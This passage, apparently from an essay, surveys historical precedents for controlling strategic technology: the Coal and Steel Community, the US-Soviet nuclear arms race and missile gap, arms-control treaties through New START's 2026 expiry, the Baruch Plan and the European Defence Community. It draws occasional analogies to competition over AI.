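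The larger countries objected for different reasons. West Germany feared a centrally planned economy and preferred to tax imported coal and rival fuels. Italy wanted to keep buying cheap American coal. France, where Charles de Gaulle had returned to power in 1958, no longer accepted the High Authority's supranational role, according to CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties*. Some French officials also complained that quotas would help Belgium by exporting its unemployment to France. Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister who chaired the meeting, said that a supranational authority should not restrict individual companies' production. The treaty gave the High Authority that power in such a crisis, provided the Council agreed.

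Belgium had threatened to cut its coal market off from the rest of the Community if it got no help. The ministers agreed that evening to raise the aid for Belgian miners from $2 million to $5 million and to allow Belgian subsidies. The crisis ended in a compromise between governments, and the High Authority paid part of the cost.

Governments did agree to declare a manifest crisis once, in 1981, after years of steel surplus. The European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's powers in 1967, set compulsory quotas for about 80 percent of steel products. Governments had first spent five years trying expensive national measures, which failed, and were glad to let officials in Brussels take the blame for closing steelworks. Alter and Steinberg add that the treaty was due to expire in 2002, so members could give the Commission great powers without fearing that it would keep them.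 In the next steel recession, in the early 1990s, they refused to give it such powers again.

### Was war "materially impossible"?

Taken literally, Schuman's claim was wrong. Each country still had its own mines and mills, and a government that wanted war could have seized them. The High Authority had no police and depended on national authorities to collect its fines. The treaty did not limit how much steel a member could use for weapons. West Germany began to rearm in 1955 as a member of NATO, and France tested an atomic bomb in 1960. By then the most dangerous weapons no longer depended mainly on coal and steel.

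A more modest reading is that France and Germany would become so economically dependent on each other that a war would do both too much damage. The Declaration gives this some support, since Schuman expected peace to come from "solidarity in production". But there was little such solidarity in the 1950s, when steelmakers sold mostly in their own countries and mines exported only a small part of their coal. The German coking coal that France had been anxious to secure mattered less than expected, because American coal was plentiful and cheap.

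The right to inspect companies may have done more for security. It let France see what the Ruhr was producing and planning without occupying it, and preparations for a war based on heavy industry would have been hard to hide. Nobody knows how well inspection would have worked against a government determined to cheat, because neither France nor West Germany was preparing to fight the other. The High Authority's experience with prices is not very encouraging, because it discovered that companies were cheating but could not stop them.

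### Why France and Germany stayed at peace

The political scientist Ernst Haas based his theory of spillover on the Community's early years. He expected companies and unions that gained from the High Authority's decisions to begin looking to it instead of their own governments, and other industries to see the benefits and ask for the same. Loyalties would gradually move to the European level, and war between members would become pointless. In 1958 Haas thought this was already happening.

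Alter and Steinberg tested these predictions against the Community's whole history and found little support for them. Companies wanted help from whoever would give it, and most preferred protected national markets to a common one. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a European Defence Community, which would have pooled armies. The six created a much wider common market in 1957, but gave its executive weaker powers than the High Authority had. Steelmakers negotiated directly with the Commission in the 1980s, as Haas had expected, but even then they did not come to support integration in general.

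Haas was partly right, because the Community did influence what came after it. Negotiators used the Treaty of Paris as a template for the common market. They also copied the procedure by which national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court, which later helped make European law effective. But governments chose to reuse these institutions, whereas Haas had expected companies and unions to pressure governments into further integration.

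The economic historian Alan Milward and the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik explain integration by national interests. Milward argues that France wanted coal and a say in Germany's recovery, and that governments integrated where this made their own states stronger. Moravcsik emphasises that governments bargained over their economic interests and used common institutions to make their promises credible. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009), a study of French diplomacy, similarly describes the Community as the result of political bargains that "any practitioner of traditional politics" would recognise. The deadline of 10 May 1950 fits this account well, as does governments' readiness to ignore the High Authority once they no longer needed it.

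Other scholars look for causes outside the six member states. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that the six came together because none of them could stand up to the Soviet Union alone, and that sharing control kept either France or Germany from dominating the group. The historian Marc Trachtenberg attributes the peace to a settlement over Germany's place in Europe, under which American troops stayed on the continent and West Germany had no nuclear weapons of its own. France could then let Germany recover because the United States would protect it if things went wrong.

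Historians cannot know how the 1950s would have gone without the Community, but they can look at countries outside it. Britain, Norway and Denmark had also fought Germany. Britain and Denmark stayed out of the Community until 1973 and Norway never joined, yet all three were at peace with West Germany throughout. This suggests that American protection and a common enemy could keep the peace without a High Authority. The comparison is not conclusive, because France had a land border with Germany and a longer history of war with it.

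Greece and Turkey, however, both joined NATO in 1952 and had the same protector and the same enemy as France and Germany, but they came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. An alliance may therefore restrain two rivals without making them trust each other. France and Germany did come to trust each other, and the Community is a plausible part of the reason.

Western European integration outlasted the Soviet threat. France and Germany adopted a common currency after the Cold War ended. By contrast, *The economic consequences of geopolitical fragmentation* shows that trade among the former Eastern bloc countries became much more difficult when Soviet power collapsed. However, American troops stayed in Western Europe, and the members had already had almost forty years to get used to integration. This is some evidence that common institutions can survive without a shared enemy, but not that rivals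 would create them without one.

Records of what ministers said in private would also help to separate the explanations. If the Soviet threat was decisive, French ministers should have talked in 1950 mostly about Soviet armies, and if Milward is right, mostly about coal and German competition. According to Poelmans, the main aim was to keep West German heavy industry from regaining its prewar strength, and another was to stop any Soviet attempt to take over West Germany.

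On balance, the bargain and the American guarantee explain more than spillover does. The guarantee made it safer for France to accept a German recovery it could not prevent, and the Community gave France some influence over how that recovery happened. Gillingham has a low opinion of the Community's economic effects, but he credits Schuman's plan with ending the contest for control of heavy industry that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganise the continent. If he is right, the agreement mattered more than anything the High Authority did afterwards. Alter and Steinberg suggest that the High Authority's weakness was useful, because governments that had seen it back down were less afraid of further integration.

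This supports only part of Djeffal's claim. The Community probably helped France and Germany trust each other, but there is little evidence that its supranational authority was the reason. The treaty also gave France equal access to coal, information about the Ruhr and recourse to a court, which a weaker institution might also have provided.

### The conditions in 1950

Schuman's offer was unusually attractive to West Germany because the country had recently lost a war and was still under occupation. It gave up little by placing its mills under a common authority, since it did not fully control them, and it gained equal status. A fully sovereign power in a strong position would have given up much more.

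The United States both pressured and protected European states. It offered Marshall aid, its programme for rebuilding Europe, on condition that the recipients worked together. It also threatened to lift the limits on German industry, which gave France a reason to act quickly. Because American troops protected France, it did not have to rely on German good faith for its survival. The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose for the United States and China would have no outside power to guarantee it.

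The six had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, so their integration looked hostile to the Eastern bloc. The project reconciled former enemies in Western Europe but added to the suspicion between the two blocs. In 1951, according to CVCE's *The signing of the ECSC Treaty*, the East German government published a brochure on the dangers of the Schuman Plan and called on French and German workers to resist it.

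All six founders were democracies, although the treaty did not require it. Any European state could apply to join, but admission needed a unanimous vote of the Council. Still, the Community relied heavily on democratic institutions. Elected parliaments approved the treaty and sent members to the Assembly, and the Court worked because governments were used to obeying judges and companies were free to sue them. The Community's inspectors, who had the powers of tax officials, would have been much less useful in a state that controlled what its companies told them.

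The small number of members also made agreement easier. France and Germany produced most of the coal and steel, so a deal between them settled the main question, and the other four could ask for special terms without blocking it. Even so, the six could not agree in 1959 on how to handle a coal surplus. Britain, then also a major coal and steel producer, had declined to take part in 1950. Its prime minister, Clement Attlee, refused to hand the economy to an authority he considered undemocratic and answerable to nobody.

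## What the nuclear arms race shows

The United States tested the first hydrogen bomb in 1952, the year the High Authority began work. The Soviet Union tested its own thermonuclear device the following August. Their race lasted into the late 1980s and cost trillions of dollars, but the war both sides prepared for never came. During the race they negotiated treaties, most of which have since lapsed.

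### The numbers

The United States had about 1,400 bombs when Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953 and more than 24,000 when he left office in 1961, according to *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998). At the peak rate, the country added about 5,000 weapons a year. *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (National Academy of Sciences, 1997) puts the American lead in numbers during the build-up at six to ten years.

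| | Peak stockpile | Usable warheads, early 2026 | Including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31,255 (1967) | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 40,159 (1986) | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| World | about 70,300 (1986) | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The American peak is an official figure from *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). The Soviet peak is an outside estimate reported by Time. The figures for 2026 come from the regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025).

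America's early lead in nuclear weapons did not last. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and had by far the most weapons for many years after that, but by the late 1960s the Soviet Union could have destroyed it in retaliation for any attack. People who expect a lead in AI to be permanent can reply that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, may help to design better versions of itself.

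Schwartz and colleagues estimate that the United States spent nearly $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars. That was about 29 percent of its military spending, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Reckoning*. The explosives were fairly cheap, and 86 percent of the money went on missiles, aircraft, defences and the systems for controlling them. The total is probably too low. It is based on the assumption that nuclear weapons accounted for 15 percent of the cost of general-purpose forces such as the army, and a 20 percent share would add $400 billion.

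### Rivalry, budgets and rival services

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, gave the best-known account of why the arsenals grew. In a September 1967 speech, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), he blamed an "action-reaction phenomenon" much like the security dilemma. He said that even the prospect of a build-up on one side would set off a build-up on the other.

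Missile defence is the clearest example. If a defence can stop half the warheads fired at it, the other side needs twice as many to do the same damage. The Soviet Union was building such a system around Moscow, and over lunch at a summit in June 1967 McNamara explained the problem to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused". The United States went on to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences, and the Soviet Union did the same a few years later.

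The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought this theory was largely a myth. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared 51 American predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, made between 1962 and 1972, with what the Soviet Union deployed. Most of the predictions were too low, so exaggerated fear could not have been driving a spiral in those years. American spending on strategic forces had also been falling since about 1961. He added that a large threat can discourage a response as well as provoke one. McNamara himself opposed a full missile defence of American cities because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it too easily.

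Wohlstetter's figures are good evidence against the view that each side always overreacted, but weaker evidence against McNamara's claim that the two sides influenced each other. The two sides plainly did influence each other over missile defence. Harold Brown, defence secretary in the late 1970s, complained that the Soviet Union built more weapons whether the United States was building or slowing down.

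Much of the American build-up had domestic causes. In the 1950s the army saw the air force taking a growing share of the budget, so it proposed nuclear weapons of its own and only later studied how to fight with them. Its war games then showed that a nuclear battlefield would require more soldiers, because so many would die. The combination of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines also grew out of competition for money, between the air force and the navy. James Schlesinger, a later defence secretary, called the strategic case for it "just a rationalization". In 1974 he ordered planners to ensure that the United States could destroy 70 percent of the industry the Soviet Union would need to recover from a war. His staff took this to mean 70 percent of every factory, which added perhaps several thousand warheads to the stated requirement. The Soviet Union had similar troubles, and in the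 1970s it deployed two missiles from competing design bureaus for much the same task.

Leaders also bought far more weapons than they thought deterrence required. In 1957 the head of the US Navy, Admiral Arleigh Burke, believed that 720 warheads on submarines would be enough, but the United States had already deployed almost six times as many. In 1962 McNamara privately told President John F. Kennedy to "take that requirement and double it and buy it". In his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), McNamara said that 400 warheads would be needed to destroy half of Soviet industry and over a third of the population, when the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200.

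Rivalry therefore explains why both countries wanted a nuclear arsenal and why they reacted to particular weapons, but not why they wanted tens of thousands of warheads. Competition between the armed services and the habit of planning for the worst explain the size of the arsenals better.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet missile programme had very high priority and might be a crash effort. Politicians and journalists began to warn of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour.

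| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | For what date |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible | mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers probable | mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 |

The first two estimates are in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and the third is in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). Even the third was too high, since the Soviet Union had four, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

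The analysts could track Soviet test flights and knew the missile's range and reliability quite well, but they had almost no evidence of how many the factories were making. In a draft briefing from February 1961, the intelligence official Sherman Kent admitted that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers at all. They gave them because the Pentagon had to plan its own forces. They reasoned that the Soviet Union could build hundreds of ICBMs and would gain a great deal by doing so. They also decided that a lack of evidence for missile bases did not mean there were none. American U-2 spy planes could photograph only part of the country, so air force officers could always argue that the missiles were somewhere else.

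In about 1958 the Soviet Union decided to deploy only a few of its first ICBMs, because they were too cumbersome, and to wait for a better design. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hid this by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he was exaggerating, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed.

Satellites ended the argument over how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. The first successful Corona spy satellite flew in August 1960. By September 1961, US intelligence agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBM bases were likely, and they had found only three confirmed complexes, all still under construction. The air force dissented and estimated about 50 working launchers, partly because it thought Moscow would not pursue such an aggressive foreign policy without the missiles to support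 it. Another satellite mission late that year proved that no vast missile fields were hidden in Siberia.

The false estimates were useful to some of the people who repeated them. They supported the air force's case for more missiles and Kennedy's attacks on the Eisenhower administration in the 1960 election. Kennedy received an intelligence briefing in July 1960, but when he asked how the United States stood in the missile race, the CIA director referred him to the Defense Department. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* allows that both the air force and Kennedy may have believed the higher numbers. It also points out that the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during these years.

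The cost of the mistake is hard to estimate. Kennedy sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes in early 1961, before the correction, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 on Polaris submarines. McNamara admitted that year that with accurate information the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. But Kennedy's administration settled on roughly this size after it had learned that the gap did not exist, so the error better explains the speed of the buildup than its final size. Some of the spending was also worthwhile, because missiles in underground silos and submarines were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers on open airfields.

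The correction may also have done harm. In October 1961 American officials announced that the United States was far ahead. Khrushchev could no longer bluff, and historians think he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the real gap.

Anyone measuring a rival's lead in AI could make the same mistakes. American analysts first estimated what the Soviet Union could build, and the public compared that figure with what the United States planned to build. The Pentagon did not start to present what Moscow would probably do until January 1960. The claim that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2017 was also based on a rival's ability and ambition, and nobody had seen such a programme. Relying on a single measure was misleading too. American analysts overestimated Soviet ICBMs but underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, and Wohlstetter found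 that by 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out.

Better satellites have not ended such errors. In 2020 American officials predicted a large rise in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) finds that this rise has not happened. But a government that learned only to distrust alarming estimates would also make mistakes. Wohlstetter thought embarrassment over the missile gap helped hide a decade of underestimates, during which the Soviet Union built a large ICBM force.

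### Do arms races lead to war?

The United States and the Soviet Union built up their nuclear arsenals without going to war with each other, but one case is weak evidence about arms races in general. Political scientists have looked for a pattern in two centuries of disputes.

In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. The evidence is weaker than it looks because Wallace counted each pair of enemies in the world wars as a separate case, so those two conflicts accounted for most of the wars. His measure also multiplied the growth in the two sides' military spending, so a rapid build-up by one state could count as a race even if the other's spending hardly grew.

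Paul Diehl redid the analysis in 1983. He combined the linked cases and counted an arms race only if both states had raised military spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years. Of the 12 disputes that followed an arms race, 3 led to war, compared with 10 of the other 74. The difference between 25 percent and 14 percent could easily be chance in so small a sample, and most of the wars had started without an arms race.

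In 1997, Susan Sample tried to settle the disagreement by testing several measures on the same disputes. She found that mutual build-ups made escalation more likely, and that some disputes that had ended peacefully were followed by war within five years. In her later work, the link held for great powers before 1945 but not afterwards, perhaps because of nuclear weapons.

These studies all started with disputes, so they could not detect whether arms races cause disputes. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison followed pairs of rivals through both quiet and tense years from 1816 to 1993. They found that an arms race raised the likelihood of both disputes and wars. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found in 2011 that the danger is concentrated in well-established rivalries.

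The hardest problem is that states arm because they expect war, which can make arms races look more dangerous than they are. Suppose there are 20 bitter disputes and 80 mild ones. Half of the bitter disputes and 1 in 20 of the mild ones end in war, whether or not the states arm. Governments can tell which disputes are bitter, so they arm in 16 of those but only 20 of the mild ones. Nine of the 36 disputes with an arms race end in war (25 percent), compared with 5 of the 64 without one (8 percent). Arms races seem to triple the risk of war, although they cause none of the wars.

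Researchers try to deal with this by comparing rivals that are otherwise alike, for example in whether they dispute territory. Rider found that rivals who dispute territory are more likely to start an arms race, and territory is also one of the most common reasons for war. But nobody can measure everything a government knew about its enemy. The research is fair evidence that an arms race is a warning sign, but weaker evidence that stopping the race would have prevented the war. It also measures military spending, so it is of little use for understanding a contest in which companies do most of the work.

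### Deterrence or luck

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons kept the peace by making the result of a war obvious. Leaders in 1914 could imagine winning quickly, but nobody could expect to gain anything from a nuclear exchange. The United States and the Soviet Union fought through allies in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and confronted each other over Berlin and Cuba, but each time stopped short of attacking each other directly. John Mueller replied in 1988 that nuclear weapons were hardly needed for this, because the Second World War had already taught both countries how terrible a major war would be, and both were fairly satisfied with what they had won.

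Other scholars think the world was lucky. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine under attack from American practice depth charges reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Scott Sagan, who studied American nuclear weapons accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), argued that large organisations cannot run such dangerous systems indefinitely without mistakes.

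Forty years without a nuclear war provide little evidence for choosing between these views. If the risk had been 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving forty years would have been 0.99^40, or 67 percent. At 2 percent a year it would have been 45 percent, and at 5 percent a year 13 percent. The record makes a very high risk unlikely, but it fits a risk of 1 percent almost as well as a risk of zero. At 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century would be only 37 percent.

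Statistical studies have not resolved the question either. Robert Rauchhaus reported in 2009 that pairs of nuclear-armed states were much less likely than other pairs to fight a war. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller showed in 2015 that this result depended on his statistical method, which implied that such pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight. They found no significant difference with a more suitable method. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought again in May 2025. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that India attacked Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles, although both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

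Waltz and Sagan can both be partly right. Fear of nuclear war probably made leaders more cautious, but it could not protect them from a faulty sensor or a submarine captain who had lost contact with Moscow. Proposals to stabilise competition over AI through mutual threats, such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rely on similar deterrence and would also have to deal with accidents.

### When arms control became possible

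After the American plan for international control failed in 1946, the superpowers agreed on very little for years. In 1963 they set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. They did not limit the weapons themselves until 1972.

By then the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles. A state that is far behind will not accept a freeze that keeps it there, and it may have good reason to refuse inspectors. Inspectors in 1960 would have discovered that most of the missiles Khrushchev claimed to have did not exist. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is a general problem, because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also show an enemy what to attack. Being observed became less dangerous once both sides had enough protected missiles to retaliate after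 any attack.

Satellites let each side check a limit without sending anyone into the other country. A missile silo takes many months to dig and cannot move, so both sides could count silos from space, but they could not see how many warheads were inside a missile. The first agreements therefore limited what satellites could count, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. This history does not show whether anyone could count or check AI in a similar way.

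### From the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the missile treaties

The superpowers found it easier to restrain other countries than themselves. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, barred all but five of its parties from having them, and in Article VI those five promised to pursue disarmament. The treaty now has 191 parties, and nine states have nuclear weapons. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty was probably not the only reason Kennedy's fear did not come true, since American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb.

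In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side only two defended sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. This removed much of the reason to build extra warheads to get through a defence. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based and submarine missiles for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers because the United States was ahead in bombers and in putting several warheads on one missile.

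The agreement's main gap was that it froze launchers without limiting warheads. Both countries put more warheads on each missile, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing for another fourteen years. Still, the agreements made the competition more predictable and began a habit of negotiation that lasted through several crises.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went much further, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Missiles on trucks are easy to hide from satellites, so inspectors also visited bases, watched the destruction and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory in each country. Earlier Soviet leaders had treated such inspections as spying.

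Before this treaty, the Soviet Union had deployed new missiles aimed at Western Europe, and NATO answered with its own from 1983. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks when the NATO missiles arrived. Moscow agreed within four years to scrap both sides' missiles, but it took a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and end the confrontation. People who favour strength in negotiations see the treaty as proof of their view, but while NATO's missiles gave Gorbachev something to trade for, they do not explain why he wanted a deal.

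The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed long-range warheads, as counted under its rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Total Inventory* (2017) attributes many of the cuts since the peak to such treaties. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reductions came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended. Some cuts needed no treaty, as when President George H. W. Bush withdrew thousands of short-range weapons on his own authority in 1991 and Gorbachev responded in kind. The treaties gave both sides a way to check the cuts and made them harder to reverse, but the end of the rivalry did more to make the cuts possible.

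### The end of New START

Nuclear arms control between the United States and Russia has been breaking down for more than twenty years. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against states such as North Korea. It left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The remaining treaty, New START, was signed in 2010 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

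When New START expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia had no agreed limits on their deployed strategic weapons for the first time since 1972, according to *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026). Knox estimated that they could add hundreds of warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years, mostly by loading weapons they already had in storage. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russian officials said they would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did.

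Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China for the failure to extend the treaty. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other state, but even 1,000 warheads in 2030 would be about a quarter of the Russian or American stockpile. The United States wants China to join the talks, but China's chief disarmament official said in April that his country had "no interest" in them while the United States had so many more weapons.

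Parity is also harder to define among three states. If the United States insists on matching Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on matching the United States, both can succeed only if China has no nuclear weapons. A deal would require at least one of the two to accept being outnumbered and to believe it could still retaliate.

The NPT remains in force, but its members cannot agree on how it is working. Their review conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without a joint document, for the third time in a row. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

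Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious disarmament talks. They quarrelled in public but worked together to remove specific commitments from the text. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the later draft no longer called for a successor to New START or mentioned keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The next review conference is due in 2031.

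## When states tried to pool strategic technology

The superpowers' treaties limited weapons that each side kept. Governments have also tried to put militarily important technology under joint control, as the six did with coal and steel. In 1946 the United States proposed sharing control of atomic energy with the Soviet Union, and in 1952 the six signed a treaty to merge their armies, but both plans failed. Narrower arrangements for civil nuclear power, uranium enrichment and nuclear inspection took effect and still operate.

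### An international owner for the atom

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee passed the question to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, recall that they started with very different views and agreed on the essentials of a plan after a month of study.

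The consultants rejected a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors. Uranium and thorium came from relatively few places, and the consultants thought competition for them could itself produce "intolerable tensions" (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). Schuman reasoned similarly about coal and steel four years later. Joint ownership would also simplify inspection, because if only an international body could mine uranium, any national mine would break the rules, whatever its purpose.

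The plan, which Atomic Archive also summarises, would have created an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still run power reactors and do other research under licence. The High Authority, by comparison, only regulated mines and mills that others owned.

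Part of the plan was for the Authority to supply national power stations with "denatured" material that nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such denaturing is not technically possible, so safe and dangerous work were much harder to separate than the consultants believed.

The consultants wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance" because they did not assume that partners would trust each other. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and could seize the plants on theirs.

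The United States would give up its monopoly in stages, releasing theoretical knowledge first and knowledge of how to build the bomb last. The report set no date for it to stop making bombs. In their covering letter, Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The chapter on the transition told Americans that if the plan broke down partway, they would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" (Atomic Archive text). This was meant to win support in Washington, but a Soviet official could read it as a reason to refuse.

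### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch's one major change was to add swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe find other important changes. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, before the United States revealed anything comparable. Washington could have taken the results and then abandoned the process without losing much.

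Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, wrote that the Soviet Union had two cards to play, because the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. The Americans, he wrote, were asking to see both cards before deciding whether to continue the game. Wallace and Acheson also thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission.

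Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance. The United States would have disarmed without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. On 31 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

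### Why the plan failed

Stalin probably wanted a bomb whatever the terms. He had started a crash programme to build one in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. In October 1946 another Soviet diplomat told an aide to Baruch that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, instead attribute the plan's failure to unfair terms, in which case a fairer offer might have succeeded.

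The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's papers that slightly complicate this picture. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But Molotov wanted to place these bodies within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto, and he was responding to American criticism that the Soviet position did not address control. The Wilson Center reads the cables as an attempt to offer a coherent alternative, not as evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement. This evidence suggests that the unfair terms were a good excuse for Stalin to refuse but not his main reason.

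Even a Soviet government more willing to cooperate would have had reason to fear inspectors, because some American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The United States also had a reason for secrecy. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and disclosing this would have weakened its bargaining position.

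American support was also weak. Many officials expected to keep the monopoly for years and saw no need to trade it away quickly. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation", a year before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

The plan was politically thinkable for less than a year. Byrnes adopted an early version of international control in December 1945, after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this brief opening to fear of atomic war, the recent experience of a world war, enthusiasm for new international bodies and the prestige of the scientists. But the American and Soviet governments were already quarrelling over Eastern Europe and Iran. By the middle of 1946, around the time Baruch spoke, the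 administration had lost any hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, though token debate continued into 1948.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think history would have had to be very different, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the United States and the Soviet Union had been roughly equal in military power. They add that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. Schuman's 1950 offer required little sacrifice from West Germany, while Baruch asked the Soviet Union to give up its chance of catching up.

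### A European army

The European Defence Community began as a way for France to avoid a German army. When the Korean War broke out in 1950, the United States wanted West German soldiers to help defend Western Europe. France, which Germany had occupied until only six years earlier, did not want a new German general staff. In October its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would include German units. Monnet drafted most of the proposal, following the logic of the Schuman Plan.

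The same six states signed a treaty on 27 May 1952. The new Community would have had an executive (the Commissariat), a Council of Ministers, an Assembly and a Court, much like the Coal and Steel Community. It would also have had a common budget and bought arms jointly. Of about 43 planned divisions, France would supply 14, West Germany and Italy 12 each, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg 5 between them. The treaty barred West Germany from building atomic weapons, guided missiles, warplanes and battleships.

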